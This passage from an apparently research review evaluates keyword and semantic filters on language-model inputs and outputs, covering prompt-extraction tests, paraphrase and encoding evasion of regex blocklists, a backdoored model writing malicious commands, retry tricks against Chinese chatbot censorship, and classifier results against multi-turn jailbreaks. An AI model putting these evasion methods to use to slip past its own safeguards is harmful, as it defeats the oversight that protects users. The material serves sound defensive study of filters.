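The perfect result is less informative than it looks, because the filter blocked replies that contained parts of the instructions and the score counted only parts of the instructions in the remaining replies. If the filter covers every string that the score counts, no delivered reply can score above zero, whatever the attacker does. In that case, the 15,000 attacks confirm that the filter's code works, but they don't show whether the secret reached the attacker in paraphrased or encoded form.

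The attacker's search relied on the same score. A message that drew out a disguised secret would have scored zero, just like one that drew out a refusal, so the score gave the attacker no reason to build on it. With the filter in place, every message scored zero, so the choice of the best five was arbitrary, though the attacker could still learn from the wording of the replies.

This makes the comparison with the other defences uneven, because the score could detect their usual failures but not the filter's.

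The 23 leaks that occurred when Deep and colleagues removed the filter from the combined defences also weaken the case for it. The highest score was 0.10, and a single secret would have added 0.30, so none of the leaks contained one. In this test, the filter's measured benefit was blocking the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions. By the same literal score, the combined defences also protected all three secrets for 500 rounds without the filter.

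Deep and colleagues acknowledge that their filter and score both miss paraphrases, indirect disclosure and encoded replies. They also did not test multi-turn attacks. The attacker learned across the 500 rounds, but each attack was a single message. Most of the team works at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and they recommend the company's tools in the paper.

The filter was tested on only one model. With no defence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also revealed all three secrets, GPT-5.4 within 10 rounds and Claude, at its worst, after 300. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude's slower result could reflect a more resistant chatbot or a less capable attacker.

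Attackers did better against similar filters in the 2024 competition that Debenedetti and colleagues describe. One team noted that attackers easily evaded substring checks and suggested that future filters look for secrets split into pieces, within one reply or across several turns. Another team noticed that some defences responded differently only when a reply contained the exact secret, which let attackers confirm a guess.

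A filter that looks for pieces of a secret can catch leaks split across replies, but it also blocks some harmless text. Suppose the secret is a code of 12 random letters and digits. A filter that matches only the whole code misses a leak split into two replies with six characters each. A filter that matches any four consecutive characters from the code catches both replies, but it would also block about 1% of replies made of 2,000 random letters and digits. With three characters, that figure rises to about 35%. Real English would match less often than random text, but the filter's operator still has to weigh catching shorter fragments against blocking more harmless replies.

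A simpler way to protect a password, which Deep and colleagues recommend, is to keep it out of the model's instructions and let another program use it, so that the model has no password to leak.

### Near copies of memorised text

Research on memorised text had already shown that a filter can block every exact match and still largely fail at its purpose. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which can breach copyright or reveal personal details. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot therefore has an option to block suggestions that match about 150 characters of public code.

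In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a stricter filter that checks each token before the model adds it. If the token would complete a ten-token sequence from a stored list, the filter blocks it and the model picks another.

The list contained every ten-token sequence that appeared at least ten times in 800 gigabytes of training text, and the model could not produce any of these sequences. To make the check fast, Ippolito and colleagues stored the list in a 1.6-gigabyte Bloom filter, a compact data structure that occasionally reports a false match but never misses a real one.

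The filter made the output of four models, with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, much less similar to the original passages on average, but some continuations were still near copies. When the filter blocked a token, a model sometimes swapped a word for a symbol, misspelled it or changed the punctuation, then continued the passage, without any instruction to disguise the text.

Ippolito and colleagues also measured how much memorised text a verbatim filter would miss in unfiltered output. They counted a continuation as memorised if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, they found twice as many memorised passages this way as with exact matching, so a verbatim filter would have missed half of them. They chose the threshold by inspecting examples and warn that it could count too many passages or too few.

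This filter removed one token at a time, so the model had to find a way around each match, whereas a filter that withholds the whole reply makes the model start again.

Later tests found the same weakness in filters that protect a chatbot's instructions. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) reports that blocking any response with a five-word overlap with the instructions cut the success rate of direct extraction to 0% on three models, but that the filter failed when capable models altered their wording.

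*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured both exact and approximate leaks of a model's secret instructions. The output filter removed text that matched the instructions. Two automated attackers tried to reconstruct them by sending repeated queries and adapting these to earlier replies. The table gives the results for one of the attackers, which was trained by reinforcement learning. An exact match means a perfect reconstruction. Semantic similarity measures how close the reconstruction is in meaning to the original, using numerical representations of the two texts.

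| Model | Exact match, no filter | Exact match, filter | Similarity, no filter | Similarity, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Falcon3 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Across both attackers and all four models, the filter cut exact matches by 80% to 100%, but similarity by only 35% to 63%. If Nayan and colleagues had used only a literal score, which counts exact matches, the filter would have looked almost completely effective on GPT-2. The remaining exact matches may be texts that the attacker assembled from several partial replies.

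Two unrelated texts can score above zero, so a similarity of 0.63 doesn't mean that 63% of the instructions leaked. But in this test the best defences reduced similarity to between 0.00 and 0.25 in most cases, so the filter's higher scores probably reflect real leakage. Nayan and colleagues were proposing their own defence, which gave them an interest in the comparison. All four models are small or old.

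A looser test than exact matching helps but still misses some replies. *PromptKeeper* (2024) compares its own defence with others, including a filter that blocks replies very similar to the instructions. That filter stopped much more than a filter on requests did, but a reply that translates the instructions into another language can score low on similarity and pass as safe.

*PromptKeeper* detects such leaks by translating foreign-language replies before comparing their words with the original, so the score can find leaks that the filter misses. The equivalent for a keyword filter against jailbreaks would be a judge that rates the delivered replies by their meaning, without access to the word list.

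### Rewording the requests that a list was built for

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, by Alexandre Maiorano, measured how paraphrasing affects a pattern-matching filter. The filter checked requests against eight regular expressions for well-known jailbreaks and attempts to make a model repeat its instructions, and returned a fixed refusal if any matched.

Maiorano first tested the filter on a simple program that imitates a vulnerable chatbot. A scanner sent 17 prepared attacks in several versions and counted every vulnerable response. The filter cut jailbreak findings from 12 to 0 and leaked instructions from 3 to 0. It left the 25 other findings unchanged because its patterns did not cover them.

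Those zeros depended on how well the list matched the test, since most of the eight patterns target the same familiar kinds of attack that the scanner sent. Jailbreak findings also fell from 12 to 0 on a second imitation chatbot that had no phrase filter, because it limited users to five requests a second and the scanner's other attacks had used up the allowance. A tester who looked only at the number of findings could have wrongly concluded that this chatbot had a defence against jailbreaks.

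For the paraphrase test, Maiorano used a larger set of 60 attack templates. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five versions of each, with instructions to keep the intent and avoid the original's telltale words.

| Type of attack | Originals blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Leak of instructions | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| Three other types | 0 of 32 | 0 of 160 |

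Paraphrase therefore lowered the block rate by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 points for leaks. The larger problem was that the filter missed most attacks even in their original wording. Of the 28 templates in the two categories the list was meant to cover, 22 (79%) got through before paraphrase, and 96% got through after it. The same list had stopped every jailbreak in the first test, but it stopped only a fifth of the jailbreaks in the second, even before they were paraphrased.

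The drop after paraphrase is also partly a result of the test design, because the paraphraser had to avoid trigger words and the filter could only look for those words. Someone who reworded a request without that aim would probably keep some of them. But an attacker who learned from each refusal could do better than a model that wrote all its versions in advance. Maiorano regards the measured drop as a lower bound for a determined attacker.

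The statistical evidence is modest. Maiorano reports *p*-values of 0.04 for jailbreaks and 0.02 for leaks, but these are calculated as if the paraphrases were independent. Five versions of one template are likely to have the same outcome, and all five blocked jailbreaks could come from the same template. Maiorano checked 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they kept their intent. If some of the others had become harmless, letting them through would not be a failure of the filter.

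An earlier version of the test contained two errors that are easy to make. It counted any reply containing "I'm sorry" as a block, but one imitation chatbot used those words in its standard answer to everything. It also sent requests so quickly that the limit of five per second blocked nearly all of them. In that version, two of the chatbots seemed to stop at least 98% of attacks. With a pause between requests, one stopped none and the other stopped 10% of the originals and 2% of the paraphrases.

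All these figures are for requests. The imitation chatbots did not write harmful answers, so the test can't show how many such answers would have reached a user. A filter on replies might handle reworded requests better, as the one in *HRGuard* did, but a word list would work only if the answers still used the usual technical terms.

### Disguised commands from a small model

Paraphrase replaces words, while obfuscation keeps the content and changes the characters used to write it. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested an output filter on both plain and obfuscated text. Their main subject is backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and set off by a trigger phrase. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, a backdoor that made it write a malicious computer command.

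The model did so in 144 of 240 replies. Fu and Gao prepared six forms of the command that would have much the same effect, then applied two filters to each. The static filter looked for known malicious strings, such as a particular web address. The structural filter first undid some common disguises, then looked for patterns in what the command would do.

| Form of the command | Static filter | Structural filter |
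|---|---|---|
| Original | 144 of 144 | 144 of 144 |
| Encoded | 0 of 144 | 144 of 144 |
| Different form of address | 0 of 144 | 144 of 144 |
| Each of three rearrangements | 144 of 144 | 144 of 144 |

The static filter caught all four rearrangements because they still contained the listed string, and missed both encoded forms, which did not. The 66.7% average is therefore a poor predictor of how the filter would do against any one attacker. It would have been 50% if Fu and Gao had written two more encoded forms, and 75% if they had written two more rearrangements.

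The 864 results are also essentially six test cases, because each form followed a fixed template and its 144 copies passed or failed together. Elsewhere in the paper, Fu and Gao report that a runtime filter caught 144 of 145 malicious outputs, so the perfect score on the original form may leave out one miss.

The structural filter had no false positives on clean replies, but its success on all six forms calls for the same caution. Fu and Gao wrote both the disguises and the rules that undo them, and did not test the filter on anyone else's disguises.

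Computer commands have a grammar, so a program can work out some of what they do without understanding ordinary language. Fu and Gao note that the same filter can't parse a fraudulent sales message, a limit that matters more for chatbots. For such text, they recommend a classifier that judges meaning, or changes to the model itself.

Each normalisation step in an ordinary word filter likewise helps only against the changes its developer foresaw, and a model that follows instructions well enough can produce many others. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, the filter stopped nearly every attack on the smallest model, which was bad at altering its own replies.

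Obfuscation can also make a model's replies less useful to the attacker. Niloy and Rahaman sent 50 obfuscated requests to each of seven small models. Their content judge rated 62.3% of the replies as at least partly harmful, the highest share among the five attack types they tried, but only 7.1% as fully harmful. The models often misread the disguised requests or answered them incompletely. Larger models make fewer such mistakes, so tests on small models may understate how useful obfuscation is to an attacker.

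### A blacklist and twenty prompts

Niloy and Rahaman also tested a keyword blacklist in front of two of their models. Its nine regular expressions targeted role-play characters, attempts to override instructions and signs of encoding. The test used 20 prompts, half obfuscated and half based on role-play. The attack success rate fell from 50% to 35% on Mistral-7B and from 45% to 25% on Llama-3.1-8B.

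With the filter, successes fell from 10 to 7 for Mistral and from 9 to 5 for Llama. These differences could easily have arisen by chance. If the runs with and without the filter are treated as separate samples, Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.52 for Mistral and 0.32 for Llama. Each prompt ran only once per condition, and the models chose their words partly at random. Another defence, which reworded the prompts, seemed to raise Mistral's successes from 10 to 12. Niloy and Rahaman caution against reading much into that increase.

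The scoring may have overstated the blacklist's effect. Niloy and Rahaman scored these runs only with their rule-based judge, which counted some refusals and many confused replies as successful attacks. If the model misunderstood an encoded request and wrote a long, useless answer, the judge would score it as a success. Blocking that request would then count as preventing an attack, even though the answer would have been harmless. Half of the prompts were obfuscated, so this could account for several of the seven successes that disappeared.

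The blacklist blocked none of ten harmless prompts, but with so few prompts, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 26%. A reminder in the model's instructions to refuse harmful requests did better than the blacklist, cutting successful attacks to 2 on Mistral and 1 on Llama, but Niloy and Rahaman did not measure how many harmless requests it made the models refuse.

### Fixed strings and repeated tries

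The studies differ in almost every respect that affects a catch rate.

| Study | Side | Size | Attacker | What the filter matched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep and colleagues | Output | 15,000 attacks in three runs | Adapts between single messages | Parts of secret instructions | No literal leaks |
| Ippolito and colleagues | Output, during writing | Four models | None | Ten-token sequences | No listed sequences, some near copies |
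| Nayan and colleagues | Output | Four models, two attackers | Adapts to earlier replies | Text of secret instructions | Exact matches down 80–100%, similarity down 35–63% |
| Maiorano | Input | 60 templates, 300 paraphrases | Automatic paraphrase, no feedback | Eight patterns | Blocked 10% of originals, 2% of paraphrases |
| Fu and Gao | Output | 144 replies in six forms | Fixed disguises | Known malicious strings | All in four forms, none in two |
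| Niloy and Rahaman | Input | 20 prompts on each of two models | Fixed prompts | Nine patterns | Success from 50% to 35% and from 45% to 25% |

The two input filters were tested on text written directly by attackers who could not respond to a block. Among the output filters, only those of Deep and Nayan were tested against attackers who adapted, and both protected a known text. No study in the table tested a word list on harmful advice that a model wrote in reply to an adaptive attacker.

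Fu and Gao's results can illustrate how much the number of turns might matter. Suppose an attacker wants 20 harmful replies and the model always complies, using whichever of the six forms the attacker requests. If the attacker picks a form at random for each reply, the static filter blocks two-thirds of the replies on average and lets about 6.7 through.

An attacker who keeps using any form that gets through and never retries a blocked one is blocked 1.3 times on average before finding one of the two forms that work. Under block and continue, this attacker therefore receives an average of 18.7 of the 20 replies, with the same filter and the same six forms.

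An attacker has less room for this kind of search when the target is a fixed secret, provided that only the exact code is useful and the filter also covers its fragments and encodings. But a paraphrase of harmful advice is as useful as the original, and the attacker can use it in every remaining turn.

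## Keyword filters observed in deployed chatbots

Researchers built most of the filters in those experiments and knew what each one matched. Companies that run public chatbots rarely publish their word lists, so outsiders have to infer how a filter works from the messages it blocks.

In the most detailed study of this kind, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) looked for filters outside the model in five Chinese services. China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid these services to generate content that may harm national security, among other things, and Ablove and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse is too unreliable to satisfy such rules.

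Three experts on Chinese information controls helped write 80 politically sensitive questions, each of which was put into English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed each of the 240 resulting queries into Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen five times, with web search turned on and a new chat opened for every query.

The study shows where real products place their filters and how consistently those filters act on the same question, but it contains no multi-turn attacks and no count of harmful turns. Its questions were about subjects such as the events in Tiananmen Square in 1989, not weapons or malware. Nobody judged which replies the filters should have stopped, so the share they stopped is not a catch rate.

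### Telling a block from a refusal

A user who reads "I can't answer this question" cannot tell whether the model wrote it or a filter did. Ablove and colleagues decrypted the traffic between their own browser and each service, which contains more than the screen displays. A model's own refusal arrives in small pieces like any other reply, and the stream ends normally, but when a filter intervenes on DeepSeek or Kimi, the stream ends with a content-filter error code. Qwen's error code also includes a field for whether the filter blocked the input or the output.

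Doubao and Baidu-Chat send no explicit error when they block a response. On Doubao, a block can look exactly like an ordinary refusal except for a separate notification suggesting a change of subject. The researchers had to infer blocks on both services from a combination of such signs, so these counts are somewhat less certain.

In one run, Qwen's model answered "Who is the leader of China?" with two sentences that named Xi Jinping. Both sentences reached the browser, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate output. A tester who did not inspect the network traffic could have recorded this as a refusal by the model.

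The study found more than 1,300 blocks but only 57 stock refusals by the models themselves. The refusals were also inconsistent, as questions that drew them did so in only three of five runs on average. The models' own contribution is probably larger than 57, because the researchers did not search systematically for longer replies that avoid the question or repeat an official account.

All five services filtered both queries and replies. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some queries after searching the web but before sending any of the model's reply.

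| Service | Queries blocked at least once, of 240 | Output blocks as a share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 78.6% |
| Kimi | 117 | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 62.2% |
| Qwen | 62 | 26.0% |
| Doubao | 14 | 11.3% |

Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many queries as Doubao, but this ratio doesn't measure how much better or stricter its word list is. The five services run different models, and an output filter has less to block when the model already avoids a subject.

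### Keyword combinations in the input filters

To find out what triggered the input filters, Ablove and colleagues extracted the names and other sensitive terms from each blocked query and sent every combination of them to the service without the rest of the question. Each blocked query contained at least one term or combination that triggered the filter by itself. Because a few words without a question carry little meaning, this is good evidence that the filters react to the words themselves. Earlier research had found similar rules in the messaging app WeChat, which blocked some words only when they appeared together.

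When the input filters on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query, they did so in all five runs. Blocking was just as consistent in shorter tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Every query that the input or output filters had blocked got past them when its wording was altered.

Literal matching would explain all of this, but a trained classifier might too. A classifier normally returns the same result for the same text, and it can react strongly to a single name. The language-model filters that Gibbs and colleagues tested seemed to react to harmful-sounding words in much the same way.

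The differences between languages are harder to explain without word lists. On Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao, the input filter blocked the same queries in Simplified and Traditional Chinese but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered them in Chinese. A filter that accurately classified questions by meaning would treat translations alike, but a word list needs separate entries for each language.

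Four of the services blocked a query in Chinese about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen crackdown. People adopted the code because censors were deleting the real date. If these filters are word lists, somebody must have added the code to them. Maintainers can add coded terms in this way, but only once the terms are common enough for them to notice.

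Evidence about the output filters is less direct, because a tester cannot choose the exact words of a reply. The researchers asked their experts which terms a reply was likely to contain. In 36% of the final queries, at least one sensitive term also triggered the input filter, so the two filters probably share some entries.

Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a block that looks like a literal keyword match. Testers asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, and it named several scientists. The whole reply vanished as soon as the name of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the peace prize, began to appear.

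In *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords*, Gazzetta infers from informal tests of DeepSeek in November 2025 that its filter judges meaning. The same word could pass in one reply and lead to a block in another, depending on how the reply framed the subject. A rule that blocks only certain combinations of words could produce the same pattern, and so could a word list running alongside a classifier. Gazzetta publishes no counts, so it is hard to separate the effect of framing from chance.

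Ablove and colleagues have published their recorded traffic, including replies that the filters later blocked, which makes a stronger test possible. If a short list of words separated the blocked replies almost perfectly from the others, literal matching would be the most likely explanation.

### Why the same question gets different results

When a user repeats a question, an input filter checks the same text each time, but an output filter may check different text because the model's wording is partly random. One reply may name a politician on the filter's list, while the next refers to the same person only as "the president".

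Output blocks were much less consistent than input blocks. Of the 349 query-service pairs with at least one output block, only 29 (8%) had one in all five runs. (The paper's figures for the individual services add up to 32, not 29.) The consistent cases tended to be questions that are hard to answer without a sensitive term. For example, DeepSeek's replies to "Who is the leader of China?" contained Xi Jinping's name.

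If each reply independently has a probability *p* of containing something the filter matches, then over five runs

chance of a block every time = *p*<sup>5</sup>,  chance of at least one block = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>.

If each of five replies independently has a probability *p* = 0.5 of being blocked, the filter blocks all five only 3% of the time but at least one of them 97% of the time. At *p* = 0.9, it blocks all five only 59% of the time. A consistent filter can therefore appear erratic to a user who sees only the question and the result.

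In Kimi's results, *p* also differs between questions. Its output filter blocked replies to 82 questions at least once. Each was run five times, and the filter blocked 203 of those 410 runs, or about half. If every question had the same 50% chance of a block in each run, the filter would have blocked about 3 of the 82 in all five runs, but it blocked 8. Some questions evidently led to a match much more reliably than others, and this kind of clustering makes block and end less effective than its simple formula predicts.

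(The paper also gives 82 as the number of queries behind Baidu-Chat's 396 output blocks, which cannot be right. With only 13 queries blocked in all five runs, 82 queries could have produced at most 341 blocks.)

Besides random wording, blocking after a web search can make output-filter results vary between runs. Kimi stopped 121 runs at this stage, before the output filter had a reply to check. If it blocked a query after the search in two of five runs and blocked the reply in the other three, the query would count as inconsistently output-blocked, even though the user never received an answer.

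Excluding runs blocked at the input, DeepSeek's output filter stopped 73.5% of runs in which the service completed a search and 11.7% of runs in which it skipped the search. Search results may add sensitive terms to the reply, but more sensitive questions may also be more likely to prompt a search.

Users can easily exploit this inconsistency by retrying. For about 320 of the 349 queries, at least one of the five identically worded attempts avoided an output block. Some of those attempts ran into another filter or a refusal, so fewer than 320 led to an answer. Kowatek's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, describes a successful retry. DeepSeek R1 displayed a complete answer to a question about Tibet, and an error message then replaced it. The reporters entered the same prompt in a new chat and got a full answer that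 stayed on the screen.

The researchers never sent a second message, so how the filters behave later in a conversation is unknown. Whenever Baidu-Chat blocked a query before searching, its traffic contained a flag called "needClearHistory", which may mean that the service removes the exchange from the model's history. Qwen sometimes displayed a warning but left the reply visible, and the user could then continue without opening a new chat. This implies that a full block on Qwen requires a new chat, which would be a form of block and end.

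### Text that arrives before the block

All five services streamed their replies, so part or all of a reply reached the user's machine before an output block took effect.

On DeepSeek and Qwen, blocked replies were on average almost as long as those that passed. Kimi's filter usually stopped the reply earlier. Baidu-Chat sent the complete text to the browser but displayed only part of it, sometimes just one or two words. Because the blocked and passed replies often answered different questions, these averages give only a rough idea of how much of any one reply got through. Ablove and colleagues left Doubao out of the comparison because it had so few output blocks.

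When a service blocked a query after completing a search, the links it had found were already on the user's machine. Kimi averaged 27 links per query, Baidu-Chat 23.6 and DeepSeek 18.

Sometimes the text was briefly visible before it was removed. When the German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek about Taiwan, the answer disappeared after a few seconds, leaving only a suggestion to talk about something else.

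When a service sends a harmful reply in full and then hides it, whether the reply counts as a delivered harmful turn depends on where the tester measures. If the service does this with every harmful reply, the filter's catch rate is 100% judged by the final screen and zero judged by the data that reached the user's machine. Hiding the reply quickly may be enough to protect a child who comes across something unsuitable, but it gives little protection against an attacker who records everything that arrives.

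The companies may have fixed some of these leaks since. Ablove and colleagues warned in their conference talk that the leaks might not last, and all five services changed between January 2025 and the paper's publication.

### Names that ended ChatGPT conversations

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not produce the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. It attributes the problem to a hard-coded filter on the model's output.

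According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, including "David Mayer" anywhere in a ChatGPT prompt ended the chat immediately. When users asked who David Mayer was, ChatGPT began to answer, stopped partway, erased the text it had displayed and showed an error message, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The filter blocked the reply and ended the chat after finding a literal match in text the user could already see.

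OpenAI later told The Guardian that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged David Mayer's name and "prevented it from appearing in responses". It has not explained why the other names were blocked. In The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), an OpenAI spokesman declined to discuss individual cases but said ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said he had not asked OpenAI to exclude him.

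The list most likely grew out of complaints about false statements. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed corporate misconduct, went to prison for bribery. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements after Hood threatened to sue, and suggests that the first name filter may have appeared then.

A false accusation can be worded in many ways, but a filter on the name "Brian Hood" blocks any version that includes it. The filter also blocks true statements that name him and any mention of other people called Brian Hood. It could still miss the accusation if the reply identified him only by his office.

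The filter stopped some harmless conversations. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student named David Mayer. Other people could also trigger the block without the user's knowledge. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that a barely legible name in an image could stop a session. A website owner could perhaps do the same by putting a blocked name on a page ChatGPT was likely to read. Nobody has published a count of how many conversations the filter ended.

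OpenAI had removed the block on "David Mayer" by 3 December 2024, but the other names still produced errors. MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group that accuses ChatGPT of bias, reported in April 2025 that "Jonathan Turley" still produced an error. It is unclear whether current versions of ChatGPT block any of the remaining names.

### The same model through a different route

The name filter affected ChatGPT but not OpenAI's API, which developers use to run the company's models in their own software. Testing the API would therefore not have detected the filter.

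Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, found a similar difference by accident while testing models on excerpts from companies' annual reports. The questions were ordinary financial ones, such as how much revenue had grown. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of them as "high risk" when they went through its developer's own API, but all 20 received answers through another company's proxy.

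These refusals were probably input blocks, because the apparent triggers were in the supplied excerpts. All three DeepSeek models in the test refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Two of Kimi's refusals concerned the clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions protests in Hong Kong, and six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

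The eight Chinese models refused 18 of 23,736 requests (0.08%), not counting 20 refusals by Kimi that the study replaced with answers from the proxy. The refusals were concentrated, with DeepSeek refusing five of the six standard questions about the company Kweichow Moutai.

Three of the eight models refused nothing, but Spörer accessed all three through proxies and warns that their developers' own APIs might filter such requests. Comparing harmful replies across models can be similarly misleading if one model runs behind its developer's filter and another does not.

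## Keyword filters compared with filters that judge meaning

ChatGPT's name filter blocked harmless replies because it could only check whether a name was present. A semantic filter judges what a text means. It may be a small classifier trained on labelled examples, or a language model that compares the text with a written policy. Such a filter could allow a class list that includes David Mayer and still block a false accusation that never names its target.

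No known study has tested a keyword list and a semantic filter against the same multi-turn attacks, so any comparison has to combine results from separate tests. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of jailbreak guardrails (not the review of multi-turn jailbreaks with the same short title), sorts filters into rule-based, classifier-based and language-model-based types. According to the survey, rule-based filters are transparent and need little computation, but they miss attacks that nobody foresaw.

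However, the only rule-based defence in its experiments was SmoothLLM, which sends the model several randomly misspelled copies of a request and uses keywords to check whether most of the replies are refusals. The average success rate of nine attacks on Llama-3-8B was 30.3% with SmoothLLM and 23.7% with no defence, and one attack accounts for the whole increase. Because SmoothLLM is very different from a list of forbidden content, the experiments don't show where a word list would rank.

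### Catch rates, false positives and delay

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six semantic filters. Five checked both requests and replies, while the sixth, GradSafe, checked only requests. The tests used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and ten jailbreak methods. The table shows how the filters handled the requests without jailbreaks and how long they took per sample.

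| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 77% | 5% | 0.455 s |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.028 s |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.219 s |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.030 s |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 s |
| o3 (a general reasoning model) | 99% | 14% | 7.22 s |

(The paper's text gives the same delays in milliseconds, but seconds are far more plausible for a reasoning model.)

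Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak method they tried. This is weaker than it sounds, because one of the filters, Prompt Guard, also flagged every harmless request. The results for o3 are better evidence. In most tests, fewer than 5% of attacks got past both its input and output checks, but they also blocked one in seven harmless requests on sensitive topics.

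Crescendo, the only multi-turn method in the test, moves from innocent questions to harmful ones in small steps. Without a filter, it succeeded on 43% of requests against GPT-4o. Llama Guard flagged 95% of the attacker's inputs but only 11% of the model's replies, so its output check can have caught at most about a quarter of the successful attacks. o3 flagged 39% of replies, so it can have caught at most about 90%. A semantic filter's catch rate on requests therefore doesn't reliably predict its catch rate on replies.

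Semantic filters also make some of the mistakes people associate with word lists. Xin and colleagues traced many false positives to terms such as "bomb" and "Nazi party" in historical questions. At least one filter blocked a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has changed over the decades.

A word list needs no model, so its running time is negligible compared with any of these delays. But most of the filters in *SoK* added no more than about half a second, and some input filters saved time by stopping the model before it wrote a reply. The same classifier added more delay when it checked replies than when it checked inputs, because it had to wait for the model to finish. A keyword filter that holds back whole replies also has to wait. The options differ more in price. At $0.0096 per sample, checking a million exchanges with o3 would cost $9,600.

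Filters that judge meaning have not been enough to stop adaptive multi-turn attacks. *SoK* tested three classifiers that read the user's messages along with the reply. Without a filter, an attack called X-Teaming, in which several models plan and revise the conversation, succeeded 91% of the time against Llama-3-8B. With the classifiers, it succeeded 95% or 96% of the time, but the test used 100 requests, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The classifiers did somewhat better against ActorAttack, whose messages were written in advance, cutting its success rate from 22.7% to between 10.7% and 22.3%.

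### Reading the reply together with the request

Anthropic has published more detailed results for one narrow subject, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trained its first Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%.

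That system had one classifier for requests and another for replies. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers evaded the reply classifier by having the model replace sensitive terms with harmless ones. The reply then made sense only to someone who had also read the request. Glukhov and colleagues describe this weakness in filters that check only the output.

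Such disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a graduate-level science test normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that combined split-up requests with disguised replies. The large gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

Their remedy, an *exchange classifier*, reads each part of the reply in the context of the conversation as the model generates it. To test several versions, they paid people to look for a single strategy that would work on eight forbidden questions. They counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

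| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

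The last system's vulnerability rate is about a quarter of the first system's, but the counts are small. If both had the same underlying rate, a split at least this favourable to the last system would occur about 15% of the time. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also used substantial effort and automated tools to find strategies that worked against the third system on all the questions.

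The last system starts with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%. In Cunningham and colleagues' example of a mid-sized model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs 8 billion.

The probe undermines the usual argument that only word lists are fast enough to check everything, at least for a company that runs its own model. A customer who uses the model through an API usually can't read its internal activations, so they have to choose between a word list and a separate classifier.

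Cunningham and colleagues also trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one spuriously high score wouldn't get a whole reply flagged. An ordinary keyword filter, by contrast, flags a reply for a single listed word.

### What false positives cost ordinary users

These false-positive rates are all small, but the mistakes add up over a long conversation. The table shows how often a conversation would lose at least one harmless reply if the filter's mistakes were independent.

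| False positives per reply | 5 replies | 20 replies | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
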